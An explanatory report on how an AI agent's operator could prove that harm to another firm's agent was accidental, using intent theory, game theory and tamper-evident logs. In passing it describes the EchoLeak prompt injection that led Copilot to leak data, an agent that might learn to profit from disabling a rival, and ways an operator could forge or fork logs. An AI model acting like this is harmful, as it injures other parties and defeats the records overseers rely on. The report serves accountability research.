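# Verifiable logs and transparency as proof that an AI agent's harm was an accident

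## What has to be shown for a harm to count as an accident

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, calling other companies' services, making purchases, and writing and running code. Its operator is the company, body or person that runs it and answers for it. When one operator's agent harms another operator's agent, the first operator may claim that the harm was an accident, meaning that neither the agent nor its operator intended the harm or knowingly accepted it. The harmed party, which includes both the harmed agent and its operator, then has to decide whether to believe a claim about what happened inside someone else's computers. Researchers have proposed several ways to check such a claim, including logs that reveal tampering, the text in which a model reasons before it acts,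 programs disclosed in advance, and re-runs of the decision.

Suppose, as a running example, that firm A's purchasing agent sends 10,000 duplicate reservations to firm B's booking system and shuts it down for an hour. A blames a retry loop. A says that B's system took longer to answer than the agent's program was set to wait (a timeout), and that the program mistook the timeout for a failure and kept repeating the request. B suspects that A wanted to block a rival. B's servers hold a precise record of the 10,000 requests, but that record appears to fit both explanations.

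Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) work through the same difficulty with a self-driving car in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*. The car enters an intersection without the right of way while another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight instead, and they collide. The self-driving car could be a reasonable one that trusted the signal, an impatient one that did not care about the risk, or a "pathological" one that looks for chances to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. Judson and colleagues point out that the reasonable and the pathological car would both give the explanation that going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. So A's explanation about the retry loop, taken alone, gives B very little evidence that the harm was an accident, even if it is true.

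B must also know that the agent was A's, which is a separate problem. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the booking example, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's service. The victim can see the traffic but can't link it to the account behind it. In the booking example, A has come forward, so only the accident claim is in dispute.

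### Four kinds of accident

People use the word "accident" for different kinds of failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes with a method adapted from the study of human error in fields such as aviation. System factors are the agent's training, standing instructions and scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes inputs and outputs between the model and its tools), which stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it, which can change with each use. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent observed, understood, decided or executed. They are the most direct cause of the harm, and they result from system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive" describes observable flaws in behaviour and implies no human-like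 mind. This report uses "beliefs" and "decisions" in the same restricted sense when it describes an agent.

For the booking example, this gives four possible accidents. The agent may have carried out a sound decision wrongly, for example if it chose to make one reservation but a fault in the scaffolding sent the request 10,000 times. It may have acted on a false belief, as A asserts. Its environment may have been misconfigured, for example if a technician at A set the waiting limit to one second when B's system normally needs three. Or the shutdown may have been an unforeseen side effect of something the agent did deliberately and correctly, such as placing thousands of provisional reservations to keep its options open. These can combine, since a misconfigured limit is a likely cause of the false belief.

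It matters which of them A names, because a specific claim can be shown to be false. If a single loop with a thirty-second waiting limit had caused the flood, 10,000 attempts would have taken about three and a half days. A flood that peaked within minutes would need a far shorter limit or many loops running in parallel. B can check the timing in its own server records without asking A.

In the scheme of Ezell and colleagues, technical documentation and change logs provide evidence about system factors, while the user's instructions and the state of the tools provide evidence about contextual ones. Reasoning traces (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) and the agent's outputs help with both, and with the third type of cause, cognitive errors. Without such material, even a well-studied failure can stay ambiguous. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through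 which an email with hidden instructions could extract confidential data. From the public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The first would be an ordinary false belief, while the second would be close to knowing acceptance of the harm.

### Negligence, knowing indifference and aim

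Showing that one of these four failures occurred does not finish the job, since A may have foreseen it, or ought to have.

| Case | In the booking example | Does the accident claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong execution | The agent decides on one reservation; faulty code sends 10,000 | Yes |
| False belief | The program takes a late answer for a refusal and retries | Yes |
| Misconfigured environment | A's waiting limit is shorter than B's normal response time | Yes |
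| Unforeseen side effect | The agent wants every provisional reservation; nobody considered the load | Yes |
| Negligence | Any of the above, where a careful operator would have capped the retries | Yes, but A may still owe damages |
| Knowing indifference | The agent or A's staff foresaw the shutdown and carried on for the sake of the bookings | No |
| Aim | The shutdown was the purpose, or a means to it | No |

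*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the best-known formal account of aim, which distinguishes intending an action from intending an outcome. Roughly, an agent intended an action if it had an alternative and expected to do at least as well from this action as from any other. It intended an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. In a case of wrong execution, nobody chose to send 10,000 requests, so even the action was unintended. In a case of false belief, the agent did choose each new request, so we have to ask whether it intended the outcome.

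*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this. On its definition, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In A's case, if the agent were guaranteed its confirmed reservation, it would have no reason to send another request, so it intended the reservation. If B's system were instead guaranteed to be down for an hour whatever the agent did, an agent that was only stuck in a retry loop would keep sending requests, while one that meant to cause the outage could stop.

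Ward and colleagues also found a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition, under which an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible, even one it cannot influence. They imagine a video recommender that gains watch-time when a user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender cannot put anybody to sleep, but under the earlier definition it intends that outcome. Ward and colleagues' definition does not count the outcome as intended, so A's profit from B's outage does not establish that A's agent intended the outage. Ill will and causation together do not establish intent either. Both papers discuss Louis, who sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

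An agent's utilities can't be observed directly, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test of intent, which is to fix the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. The test can mislead. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to the danger, in which case the experimenters had changed more than the outcome.

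A bigger gap for the accident claim is that an agent can foresee a harm without intending it. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Under their definition, he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car would have survived. But Alice would not call the loss an accident, since Bob knew it would happen. A purchasing agent that foresees B's shutdown and goes on booking would likewise count as not intending the harm.

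Criminal law classifies states of mind like Bob's, and Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, sets out the hierarchy that common-law courts use. Direct intent means aiming at a result. Oblique intent covers side effects that the person knows are "practically certain", in the words of the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes. Next comes recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and then negligence, where the person was unaware of the risk but should have known. Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than as a goal. His companion article, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to cover such side effects. In the table, "knowing indifference" includes both oblique intent and recklessness. An accident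 claim therefore needs evidence of what the agent and its operator foresaw as well as what they wanted.

Automation makes it harder for an operator to deny having foreseen a harm. Ashton notes that a tiny chance of a bad outcome grows large over many repetitions. If each purchase carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a runaway loop, an agent that makes 10,000 purchases has about a 63% chance of at least one. An operator who knew the risk per purchase and could work out the overall risk was taking a substantial risk.

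If A never thought about the matter, the question is what it should have thought. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare a driver who has had several beers and considers himself safe, and a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that came with it. In both cases they replace the person's own probability with the one he ought to have had. Their degree of blameworthiness is the amount by which the action raised the probability of harm over an alternative, reduced if the alternative would have cost more:

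blame = (increase in probability of harm) × (1 − extra cost of the alternative ÷ N)

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it determines how much the cost of an alternative can reduce blame. Suppose N is 100 and the alternative is a cap on retries that costs 1 and removes the risk entirely. Using the 63% from above, A's blameworthiness for running the agent uncapped is 0.63 × 0.99, or about 0.62. If we used A's own belief that a runaway loop could not happen instead of the 63%, it would be zero.

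What an operator should have foreseen also changes over time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence is hard to apply to users of agents while the agents' decisions remain unforeseeable, but becomes easier to apply as their typical failures become common knowledge. Lawyers may also come to expect records as part of due care. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a standard for developers that would require long-running agents to keep logs from which people can reconstruct "when delegation became drift". The best evidence that the loop misread a timeout may then also be the best evidence that A was careless.

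### The agent's intent and the operator's

Most of these definitions apply to a single decision-maker, but the booking example has at least two. Suppose an employee of A removes the retry limit and sets the waiting time below B's normal response time, knowing the harm that will follow. The agent is only trying to make a reservation, so examining the agent alone will support the accident claim. Conversely, Chocron and colleagues note that agents working over long periods may derive intermediate goals that their operators never specified, so a purchasing agent might learn that it gets better prices when B is offline. A's staff would be innocent, but the accident claim would still be false, and B would have good reason to expect the harm to happen again.

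According to Ashton, intent in an algorithm may not establish intent in its owner, though it can be evidence of it, and courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge under certain circumstances. *Operational Agency* (2026) looks at the goal that people built into the system. A broad goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" may point more to recklessness or negligence in those who set it than to a specific intent to harm. An instruction to secure the reservation at any cost would count against A in the same way.

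The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton recounts. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. A fault cut off its market data, and forced sales went through to B2C2's trading program at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades. B2C2's programmer had written the extreme price into the program nine months earlier so that it could operate safely when no market data arrived. Because the programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), the court looked to the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the code. It asked whether he knew that anyone accepting such a price must be making a mistake, and whether he had designed the program to profit from that. Quoine could not establish this and lost. The court's reasoning applies to A's retry loop if the loop is a fixed piece of code, but it applies much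 less well to behaviour that a model learned in training, where no programmer wrote the decision down.

### Four links in a proof

Suppose A wants to prove its claim rather than merely assert it. It needs four things to be true together.

1. The record is complete. The action log, the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, messages and outputs, has no missing entries. Tamper-evident logs serve this link: they make later deletion or reordering detectable, though they cannot prevent it.
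2. The record is true. Its entries match what happened. Records that outsiders hold serve this link, and so does attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which program ran on it.
3. The declared program produced the action. A policy or program that A published beforehand gives B something to compare against. Attestation and an unchanged replay, which runs the program again on the logged inputs, can then tie that program to the flood.
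4. That program was not aiming at the harm, or going ahead in the knowledge of it. Reasoning traces bear on this, provided that they are faithful, meaning that they state the considerations which in fact drove the action. So do program inspection (examining the code or model to learn what it would do) and replay with deliberately altered inputs.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Such proofs can let A provide some of this evidence without disclosing its business secrets, but they don't add a step to the argument that the harm was an accident.

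A tamper-evident log can be complete and still be false, because it preserves whatever A's software writes at the moment of the event, including false entries. B's server records help to check it, since every request that reached B should also appear in A's log. The records of the vendor that hosts the model help too. According to Chocron and colleagues, the vendor sees the calls to the model but not the agent's external actions, its tools or any processing on the operator's side, so its records can confirm little beyond what the model received and answered. The vendor may also have deleted those records or never stored them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, a model developer, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing.

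Much of the technical work on machine intention concerns the fourth link and assumes the others hold. Judson and colleagues, for instance, start from the car's logs and the program its controller supplies. That is reasonable for a court that can compel disclosure, but B cannot, and it would learn nothing from a flawless analysis of the wrong program. The fourth link also covers only the program. Establishing why an employee of A chose a one-second limit takes emails, change logs and witnesses.

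### How much a piece of evidence is worth

B will rarely get all four links in full. It gets pieces of evidence, and it can weigh them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information. Let B start at 70% for accident and 30% for deliberate harm, where "deliberate" covers both aim and knowing indifference. A now produces something that B would see in 90% of accidents and in 30% of deliberate harms. Out of 100 such cases, 70 are accidents and 63 of those come with the evidence; 30 are deliberate and 9 of those come with it. B is looking at one of the 72 cases with the evidence, and so:

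probability of accident = (0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 ÷ 0.72 = 87.5%

If a deliberate offender can produce the same evidence just as often, the 9 becomes 27, the fraction becomes 63 ÷ 90, and B is back at 70%, so the evidence has made no difference, however much of it there is. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which was 3 to 1 in the original example. The harder the evidence is for a deliberate offender to produce, the higher the ratio. A's spoken explanation has a ratio near 1, since a saboteur would tell the same story about the timeout.

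The agent's conduct in a single episode can also be weak evidence for or against intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that an agent acting at random may by chance behave exactly like an intentional one. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) uses a numerical measure of intention and adds altered versions of the scenario when one event leaves the result undecided.

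The result also depends on B's starting estimate. If B had begun at 30% for accident, because A had flooded a competitor before, the same evidence would have raised the estimate only to about 56%. A second piece of equal strength would raise the original 87.5% to about 95%, but only if it is independent of the first. If both come from a server that A controls, an offender able to forge one can probably forge the other, so the second piece adds much less than independent evidence would.

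## What a harmed agent gains by checking the claim

B needs its estimate to decide whether to keep dealing with A. Game theorists study such decisions with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, cooperating may earn more, because the other player can respond to a defection by defecting in later rounds. In the booking example, A cooperates by sending requests at a normal rate and defects by flooding B with them. B cooperates by serving A and defects by blocking it.

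An execution error turns an intended action into its opposite. B sees the flood but can't tell whether A's agent intended it. B may therefore disbelieve a true accident claim (a false rejection) or believe a false one (a false acceptance).

### How one slip ends cooperation

Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy for this game. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose both sides use it and A slips once. B defects in the next round, A defects in the round after, and the two take turns harming each other until another slip either restores cooperation or leaves both sides defecting. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four combinations, however rare the slips are. Each player then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*,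 credit Molander with showing in 1985 that arbitrarily small error rates make tit-for-tat collapse.

A stricter rule, which game theorists call "grim", never cooperates again after a single defection. Suppose that each side errs in 5% of rounds and nobody harms the other on purpose. The chance that a round passes without an error is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so 9.75% of rounds contain one. Cooperation then lasts 1 ÷ 0.0975 rounds on average, or about 10. Now suppose that the players can verify 90% of those rounds as accidental and excuse them. Only 0.975% of rounds end cooperation, and it lasts about 103 rounds. More generally, if r is the rate of false rejection:

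average length of cooperation = 1 ÷ (0.0975 × r)

Halving the rate of false rejection doubles the length.

Some language models have played much like the grim rule. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) matched GPT-4 with an agent that defected once and then cooperated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes GPT-4 as shifting permanently to defection after a single defection like this. An error rate of 5% is also not unrealistically high for such agents. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that, in about 7% to 21% of rounds, six newer models departed from the simple rule that their play most resembled. Not every departure is a mistake or harmful, but if every one were both, two grim players would cooperate for about seven rounds at the lower rate and fewer than three at the higher.

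### How many lies a check can let through

Excusing more accidents is only half of the problem, since a cheat will also claim an accident. Let g be what A gains from one deliberate harm, V the value to A of future cooperation with B, and f the probability that A's false claim passes the check. If A cheats, it gains g for certain and loses V with probability 1 − f. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

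g ≤ (1 − f) × V, which is the same as f ≤ 1 − g/V

Suppose flooding B for an hour would win A €20,000 worth of B's customers, and access to B's system is worth €100,000 to A in the long run. To deter A, the check may pass at most 80% of false claims. At 80%, A's expected loss is 0.2 × €100,000 = €20,000, which equals its gain. At 90%, the expected loss falls to €10,000, and A nets €10,000 by cheating. If the gain exceeds V, the value of access, perhaps because A is about to leave the market, no check will deter A. The relevant pass rate, f, is the rate for a cheat who knows about the check and has prepared for it.

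So a fairly poor check can be good enough when the relationship is valuable. But V itself depends on false rejections. Say that each round of normal dealings is worth €1,000 to A. If B never excuses anything, cooperation lasts about 10 rounds and V is only about €10,300. A temptation of €20,000 is then too large to deter, even though no false claim ever succeeds. If B excuses 90% of accidents, V rises to about €102,600 and the limit on f is back at roughly 80%. (This leaves out the cost of the accidents themselves and the small chance that an honest A is wrongly rejected in the same round.)

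Putting the two formulas together gives the largest temptation that B can deter:

largest g = €10,300 × (1 − f) ÷ r

The fraction is the rate at which the check catches cheats divided by the rate at which it wrongly rejects honest agents. A check that catches half of all cheats and rejects 10% of honest agents multiplies the deterrable temptation by five, to about €51,000. The same kind of ratio determines how much a piece of evidence changes B's estimate under Bayes' rule.

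### Experiments in which people could see the intention

In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) tested how people play when they know for certain what their partner intended. Participants played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money at a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so a pairing lasted about eight rounds. The computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3 or 8, depending on the session. In the main condition, players saw both their partner's actual move and the intended one. The comparison groups either saw only the actual move or played without errors.

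| Benefit to the partner, for a cost of 2 | Errors, intention hidden | Errors, intention visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% of moves cooperative | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Seeing intentions brought cooperation back to roughly the level of a game without errors. The effect was larger when the benefit was low. In that case, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone) with hidden intentions is for both players to always defect, but cooperation becomes an equilibrium too once intentions are visible. Always defecting had the highest expected payoff when intentions were hidden, at 3.7 points. When they were visible, it earned 4.1 points, while the best intention-based strategies earned 5.5.

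Most players did respond to intention. When a partner's intention and action had differed, the player's next move matched the intention in 82% of cases. Rand and colleagues also estimated which strategies best explained the choices. Strategies that responded to intention alone accounted for 55% of players at the low benefit and 52% at the high one. (Their headline figures of 77% and 69% for players who disregarded outcomes also include people who always cooperated or always defected.)

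These numbers are an upper limit on what B could gain, because the information the experimenters provided was free, instant and never wrong. The groups with hidden intentions also came from an earlier experiment, so the experimenters did not randomly assign players to the conditions.

That earlier experiment shows what people do without such information. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran the game with hidden intentions and several levels of benefit. Where the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, players cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. After a partner's first defection, they kept cooperating in 63% to 77% of cases, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many said afterwards that they were giving their partners the benefit of the doubt and would retaliate only after a second or third defection. FORRT's atlas of replication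 studies lists one repeat of the experiment, which succeeded.

The 2012 results also suggest that a check is not worth making when players' ordinary patience already makes up for the errors. With the benefit at 8 points, Fudenberg and colleagues halved the error rate to 1/16, and players cooperated 82% of the time, about as often as they did without errors (78%). At that error rate, a check could have added little.

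Stating an intention is a much weaker substitute for letting the other side see it. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let participants in a similar game announce their intended action, with nothing to back it up. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns from cooperating were high and reduced it when they were low, whereas visible intentions helped most when the returns were low. So a check seems most valuable when each side has a real temptation to cheat, and A's word alone may be enough if A and B both have a lot to gain from continuing.

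### Forgiving without evidence

B could also skip the investigation and forgive some harms at random. Generous tit-for-tat does this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) pits language models against fixed opponents, including a version of this strategy that forgives 10% of defections. Random forgiveness takes no effort to administer and breaks the cycle of retaliation.

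The weakness of random forgiveness is that it treats accidents and deliberate harms alike. If B softens the grim rule by forgiving 80% of all harms, its false rejection rate r is 20% and its false acceptance rate f is 80%. The fraction (1 − f) ÷ r is then 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1, and it stays at 1 for any other percentage. Cooperation lasts about 51 rounds instead of 10, but the largest temptation B can deter is still €10,300. Below that amount, random forgiveness may be all B needs. But B can still forgive too much, because real business relationships also end for other reasons. As B forgives more, V stops growing while f keeps rising, so A has less and less to fear.

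Under "contrite" tit-for-tat, a player who defects by mistake accepts one round of punishment without striking back, and both players then return to cooperation. This needs no proof of intention, and a deliberate offender has to accept the punishment too. But both sides must agree on what happened. If B believes that A flooded it with traffic and A's own records show normal traffic, A will take B's punishment for an unprovoked attack and retaliate. The two sides therefore still need evidence of what A's agent did, even if they don't need evidence of why.

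A third option is to infer the intention from past behaviour. Mahadew and Shock built agents (not language models) that do this with Bayesian reasoning, treating the partner's action as a noisy sign of its hidden intention. If such an agent judges a single defection by itself, it will call it an accident only if it was already more than 1 − ε sure that the partner would cooperate, where ε is the error rate. At a 5% error rate, that means more than 95% sure. In the experiments, the agents look further than one round. When two of them played each other at a 5% error rate, they cooperated more than agents that took every action at face value. Between 10% and 15%, their cooperation collapsed to about a quarter of rounds. Each agent retaliated after a run of errors and took the other's retaliation as a sign of hostility, so both became more convinced that the other was hostile. Against a partner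 playing tit-for-tat, which forms no beliefs about intentions, the inferring agent kept an advantage at almost every error rate.

B therefore can't infer A's intent from A's conduct when accidents are frequent and both sides are guessing, which is when B most wants to know it. Independent evidence about the incident could interrupt the spiral, because it doesn't depend on what B already believes about A.

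### Apology, compensation and language-model agents

Compensation could reduce the need for a check, since A can pay for the damage whether or not it meant to cause it. If A pays an amount c after every harm, its gain from cheating falls to g − c, and the limit becomes f ≤ 1 − (g − c)/V. With g at €20,000, V at €100,000 and c at €15,000, the check may pass up to 95% of false claims instead of 80%. If c covers all of g, B can accept every claim of an accident without checking it.

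Compensation has two problems. First, B can measure its own loss but not A's gain, so a payment that covers B's loss may still leave A with a profit from the customers B lost. Second, honest agents also pay. If A has an accident in one round out of 20, paying €15,000 each time costs it an average of €750 a round, out of a relationship worth €1,000 a round. This lowers V, which lowers the 95% limit. Compensation therefore works best where accidents are rare, while an honest operator that makes frequent errors has good reason to prefer proving its innocence.

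Recent experiments with language models have had mixed results on whether a costly apology restores cooperation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the experimenters made an agent's opponent betray it in one round of a game about profits, and the agent retaliated at once. In the next round, they had the opponent make a move that favoured the agent, which they call an apology, and the agent resumed cooperating.

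In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with four models, each paired with a copy of itself. They told both agents how a previous round had ended, let each apologise and offer compensation, and then had both choose again. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the first agent had defected against a cooperating partner. All four models apologised every time.

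| Model | Trials with compensation | Both cooperated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 1 |

With Claude Opus 4.8, both agents cooperated more often after an apology without payment (9 of 16 trials) than after one with it. With Mistral Large 3, the paying agent cooperated in 18 of its 30 trials and the injured one in only one. So a payment did not reliably predict the payer's behavior or persuade the recipient to cooperate. Because the agents chose whether to pay, these figures don't isolate the effect of payment. The prompts also presented the earlier defection as a choice, not an accident, so the results are more relevant to apologies in general than to claims of accident.

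Other experiments introduce real execution errors. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write whole strategies for the repeated game, then ran these as programs. The models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies on request, and the cooperative and neutral ones mostly resembled tit-for-tat. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this with four newer models. He simulated populations of 12 agents in which successful agents were copied until only one type remained, with and without a 10% chance that each move would flip. Starting from equal numbers of each type, errors made aggressive agents more likely to take over for all 12 combinations of model and prompting style. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, aggressive takeovers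 rose from 2% of runs to 24%, and with GPT-5.4 Mini from 2% to 14%. He found no firm evidence that newer models cope with errors better than older ones.

So strategies written by current models suffer from errors much as the theory predicts. Agents in Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment and in Zúñiga Bolívar's could not see proof of what their partners had intended. The direct evidence that such proof restores cooperation comes from human players, and it may not apply to language models.

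### When proof of an accident changes nothing

Some players do not excuse a harm even when they believe it was an accident, though the argument so far assumes that B will. At the low benefit, Rand and colleagues attributed about 15% of the play to a strategy that responds to a partner's defections even when the partner plainly meant to cooperate. They suggest that such players may dislike ending up with less than their partner, or may worry that the partner will expect the accident to be misread and start defecting first. In the second case, proof fails because B does not know whether A trusts B to accept it.

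People give even less weight to intention when they will not meet again. Rand and colleagues cite a one-shot experiment by Cushman and colleagues (2009) in which no participant responded to intention alone, about 37% responded only to the outcome, and about 47% responded to both. Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared moral judgements in ten societies, eight of them small-scale, and found that the weight people gave to intentions varied greatly between them.

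For software agents, the norm may be a configured rule. Suppose B's system automatically bans any client that sends more than 1,000 requests in an hour. Even if A proved that a retry loop caused its flood of requests, the ban would stand. If A assumes that proven accidents are excused, it may see the ban as a hostile act and retaliate. The cycle of retaliation can then follow even though A's explanation was true and B accepted it.

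A rule that ignores intention can be reasonable. It takes little effort to apply, B can't be misled by a false excuse, and A has a reason to prevent accidents as well as deliberate harm. B may also have good reason to leave after a genuine accident, because proof that A's agent is not hostile doesn't show that it is safe. If A's agent causes harm in 5% of rounds and does B some good in the other 95%, B gains from continuing only if the average harm is less than 19 times the benefit of a normal round. The drawback of such a rule is that, under the grim strategy, two honest but fallible parties lose each other's business after about 10 rounds.

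A and B can avoid the mismatch by settling the terms before anything goes wrong. They would have to agree which records A must hand over and how quickly, how sure B must be that the harm was an accident, and what a successful proof excuses. A proof might lift the ban, for example, but leave A liable for the lost hour. They would also need to limit how many proven accidents B has to put up with. Such an agreement gives A a reason to keep the records in advance, and it lets A recognise a penalty as the agreed consequence of a harm rather than a new attack.

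## Action logs that reveal tampering

Under such an agreement, A would hand over its action log after the flood. B would need to know that A's software wrote the log during the flood and that nobody has changed it since. An ordinary log is a file on A's computers, and anyone at A with the right access can delete a line. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable with fingerprints, which programmers call hashes. A fingerprint is a short value that a program computes from data of any length. The common method SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes. If one character of the data changes, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint does not disclose the data.

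### Chains, keys and trees

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, compute the fingerprint h of entry k like this, where H is the fingerprint function:

h(k) = H(h(k − 1), entry number, entry type, H(content))

Suppose A's log has three entries: the agent requests a reservation, no answer arrives within the waiting limit, and the agent sends the request again. If someone at A later rewrites the second entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does the fingerprint of the third. Anyone who noted the original last fingerprint can recompute the chain and detect whether any entry up to that point was rewritten, deleted or reordered.

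An intruder who takes over the computer could recompute the chain too. In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey described a defence that uses a fresh secret key for every entry. The logging program computes a code from the entry and the current key, derives the next key with a function that nobody can run backwards, and erases the current key. Someone outside keeps a copy of the first key and can use it to derive all the others and check every code. An intruder who breaks in at entry 600 finds only key 600. He can forge everything from there on, but he can't recover the earlier keys, so he can't change the first 599 entries without being detected. Bellare and Yee called this property forward integrity.

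Erasing keys protects A against outsiders and against an employee who gains access later. It protects B much less, because A ran the computer from the first entry and could have kept a copy of every key.

Chains are also inefficient when B needs to check only one entry. To show that entry 600,000 belongs to a log of a million entries, A would have to send a fingerprint for each of the 400,000 entries after it, which is at least 12.8 megabytes. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. In a log of eight entries, the program combines the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2 into one, those of 3 and 4 into another, and so on, until it has four. It then combines those four into two, and those two into a single fingerprint for the whole log, called the root.

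Suppose B holds the root, and A wants to prove that entry 3 is in the log. A supplies entry 3, the fingerprint of entry 4, the combined fingerprint of entries 1 and 2, and the combined fingerprint of entries 5 to 8. B computes a root from these and checks that it matches the one B holds. The proof takes three fingerprints for a log of eight entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a million entries it takes 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes each they come to 640 bytes.

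The tree can also prove consistency, meaning that a later log contains an earlier one unchanged. If B noted the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight, A supplies the combined fingerprint of entries 5 to 8. B combines it with the old root and should get the new one. If A had altered any of the first four entries, the result would not match the new root. Crosby and Wallach developed such trees for tamper-evident logs in 2009. Certificate Transparency, a public system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity, uses both kinds of proof.

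### Why the operator's own log proves little

All of these checks compare the log with a fingerprint that B trusts. If B gets the fingerprint from A together with the log, A can build a new log and a new fingerprint to match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for AI agents that takes about 48 microseconds per entry. At that speed, A could rebuild a log of 20,000 entries, one for each request and one for each timeout, in about a second.

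A could also keep two logs, showing B one full of timeouts and its own auditors one with normal traffic. Each log would pass every internal check, and only someone who compared the two would notice the discrepancy. Engineers call this a fork, or equivocation.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tried four kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, and counted how often their checks noticed:

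| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and outside copy of the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forking the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the very last entry because no later entry depends on it. The first two columns overstate how well a chain would work in a dispute like B's. A chain catches a changed entry only if the tamperer leaves the later fingerprints unchanged, and A would have no reason to do that. Only the last column applies to an operator who rebuilds everything.

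### Fingerprints that outsiders hold

A can fix this by depositing the root with an outside party at regular intervals, before any dispute arises. The outside party receives only 32 bytes each time and learns nothing about A's business. After the flood, A can still rewrite entries logged since the last deposit undetected, but not earlier ones.

The outsider can be a timestamping service, a public log like Certificate Transparency, or B itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single company can alter it. They argue that anyone can check a blockchain, while the other options require A and B to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They concede that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have agreed on one, and they did not measure these alternatives. A and B already do business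 and could name a trusted party in their contract, so a blockchain seems unnecessary for them. It would be more useful between agents whose operators have never dealt with each other.

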